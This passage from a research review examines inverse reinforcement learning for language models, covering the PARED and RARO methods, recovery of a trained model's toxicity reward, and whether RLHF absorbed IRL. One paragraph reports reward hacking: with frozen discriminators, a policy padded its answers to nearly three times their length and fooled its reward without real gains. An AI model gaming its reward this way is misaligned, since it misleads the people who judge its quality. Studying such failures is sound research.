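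The main experiment used 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once for an adult and once for a child, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. A single language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, was trained to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. During RL, the discriminators were repeatedly retrained on the model's latest answers.

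The researchers compared each trained model with the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table gives each trained model's win rate, excluding ties.

| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
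| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | |
| DPO, with the expert's answers as winners | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| RL on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED on its own did worse than fine-tuning, but using it after fine-tuning added 6.8 points, with gains for both audiences. The 95% interval for PARED after fine-tuning (83.0 to 88.2%) is above the interval for fine-tuning alone but overlaps with the one for DPO (78.9 to 84.7%), so the lead over DPO could be chance. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone reached 57.9% and PARED after fine-tuning reached 65.5%.

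Two of PARED's eight numbers are Gemma's quality scores, so its success might have come from those scores rather than from the demonstrations. The third row of the table shows a control that maximizes the two scores directly, which made the model worse after fine-tuning. The discriminator evidently learned something from the demonstrations about how to weigh the scores.

In a repeat of the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the control instead did better than PARED. Direct training on the two scores won 75.9% of its comparisons, while PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% and fine-tuning alone won 50.1%. On a different set of prompts with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED again beat fine-tuning, and there it did better without fine-tuning first (71.7%) than with it (66.6%).

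The reward is small enough to see how it went wrong. In one run, the discriminators were trained once and then frozen. Their weights on length were positive, so training lengthened the language model's average answer from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the end, the discriminators scored a randomly chosen expert answer above a randomly chosen model answer only about 8% of the time, yet the model won just 58.1% of its comparisons. When retraining continued, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked almost as well as retraining with it included, with win rates of 83.7% for frozen discriminators and 84.6% for retrained ones.

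One result fits poorly with the idea that PARED works by imitation. The distance between the distribution of the model's eight numbers and that of the demonstrations shrank when training began from the original model, but it grew in the runs that began from a fine-tuned model, where PARED did best in the main experiment. Some of the gain may come from pushing the model past the demonstrations in a direction that the judge scores higher.

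PARED infers a reward from responses GPT-5.1 wrote when instructed to answer suitably for a child or an adult. No human wrote any of the demonstrations, although the paper's title describes aligning AI by imitating humans. The researchers acknowledge this, along with their reliance on a single AI judge that may reward style or length. The results are good evidence that the method can extract a usable reward from demonstrations, at least for small models, but they don't yet show what it would learn from people.

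### RARO

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, makes the discriminator more elaborate instead of simplifying it. One language model serves as both the policy and the discriminator, called the critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it is given that answer and an expert's, reasons about both, and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy would learn from noise.

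Two of the three tasks have automatic checks, which RARO didn't use in training. These checks make it possible to measure how much worse a reward inferred from demonstrations performs than a correct, hand-written one.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | RL on the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

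RARO recovers most of the benefit on the puzzle and a good part of it in mathematics. These tasks suit it because the expert's answers are correct, so recognizing the expert's answer largely means recognizing the correct one. In the third task, writing poetry, style could identify the expert as easily as quality could. RARO's poems still beat the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning, though the judge was again an AI, GPT-5.

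### Recovering a trained model's reward

IRL can also take a language model as the demonstrator. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RL on a known reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. They looked for a scoring function that rates non-toxic text from the trained model as far as possible above toxic text from the original, an approach similar to Ng and Russell's (2000).

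The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training new models on them reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RL, 6.7% after RL on the original reward and 6.2% after RL on the recovered one.

The ambiguity familiar from inverse reinforcement learning also reappeared. Over 60 rounds of training, the method produced 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified text about equally well but differed in how heavily they penalized toxic text and how highly they scored the rest. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because practitioners can choose among the rewards or average them.

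The researchers hope such methods will help people audit models whose training is secret. Their experiment was an easy test of this, because they knew that toxicity was the goal and sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic before the inference began. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal usually doesn't know what it is. The method infers the goal of a trained model, so its results reflect people's preferences only to the extent that training put them there.

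### Had RLHF already absorbed IRL?

Wulfmeier and colleagues reserve the name IRL for learning from demonstrations, as Christiano and colleagues did, but names can persist out of habit, so this usage is weak evidence on whether RLHF replaced IRL. The experiments are better evidence. If RLHF had fully replaced IRL, learning a reward from demonstrations should add nothing once a model has been fine-tuned on them. PARED's gains suggest that it does add something, though they come from small models and AI judges, and the Gemma result leaves some doubt about how much the demonstrations contributed.

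The absorption claim still holds in its narrower form, as a claim about inference. DPO ran unmodified on PARED's data, with the expert's answers in place of the ones a rater preferred. PARED trains its policy with the same kind of RL and the same drift penalty as RLHF. RLHF made only partial use of demonstrations, one of IRL's sources of data. But OpenAI could have learned a reward from InstructGPT's demonstrations, which covered 13,000 prompts, with much the same tools it used on the comparisons.

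The equivalence between fine-tuning and IRL is weak support for absorption because it makes IRL too broad a category. If SFT is IRL, then InstructGPT's developers were already doing IRL in the first step, before they had collected any comparisons. If next-token prediction is IRL too, then so was GPT-3's training, and calling RLHF a form of IRL is no longer informative. The claim needs a stricter definition of IRL, such as recovering a reward from people's choices and then using it to judge new behavior. RLHF's reward modeling meets that definition, but its supervised first step does not.
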